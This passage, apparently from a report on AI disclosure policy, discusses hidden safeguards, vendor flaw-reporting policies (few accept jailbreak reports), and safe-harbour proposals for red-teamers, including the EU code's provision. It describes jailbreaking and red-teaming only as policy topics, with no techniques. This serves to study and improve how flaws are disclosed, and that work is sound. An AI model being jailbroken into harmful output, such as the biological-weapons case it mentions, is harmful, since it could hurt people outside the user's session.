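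Under Swire's model, a hidden safeguard is appealing because attackers who don't know it exists can't easily practise against it. But honest users can't report a false positive they don't know about, and they may blame the AI model for poor work. Anthropic's explanation also implies that the company released a safeguard before it was ready for hostile scrutiny.

### Flaw reports and safe harbours

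Someone who finds a jailbreak outside these programmes may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40% ran paid bounties, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems.

Vendors that did mention them mostly wanted conventional security bugs. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted such reports. Safety flaws fared much worse:

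| Type of flaw | Policies that mention it | Accept reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 7 | 1 |

Only three of the 264 vendors, or about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreaks as eligible flaws. This figure somewhat understates how open the industry is, because a few large companies, including Google, handle abuse risks through a separate channel.

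The companies give reasons for these exclusions. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one may be "completely infeasible". OpenAI says that some problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excludes those that researchers can't reproduce consistently. Google's first point holds for a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is a poor reason to ignore a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, which could harm people outside the session.

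Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would file standardised reports on safety problems as well as security bugs. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes that legally protect people who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The PHP team's experience suggests that such a centre would need enough staff to reject large numbers of bad reports.

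An earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and others, 2024), asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. In total, that is about 54 vendors, or one in five of those studied. A company's promise also can't change the US ban on circumventing technical protections, although the Copyright Office doubts that the ban is the main obstacle.

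The main difficulty for companies is that a researcher's request looks exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic's list of restricted uses classes red-teaming itself as high-risk because its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with what permission. If a company had to leave an account open whenever the user claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim.

This is a good argument against unconditional protection for accounts, but a weak one against protection from lawsuits. The filters could still block a researcher's requests, and the company could still suspend the account while it investigated. It would have to restore the account and refrain from suing only if the researcher had followed published rules and reported the flaw. Swiss Post already offers legal protection on similar terms to anyone who attacks its voting system. Companies can also vet researchers in advance,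 as Anthropic does for some users who need a model without these filters, but this lets the company decide who can scrutinize it.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to take legal action against them for good-faith testing. They may delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing it would materially increase the risk. The companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so an uninvited researcher who finds a jailbreak still depends on the company's policy for legal protection.
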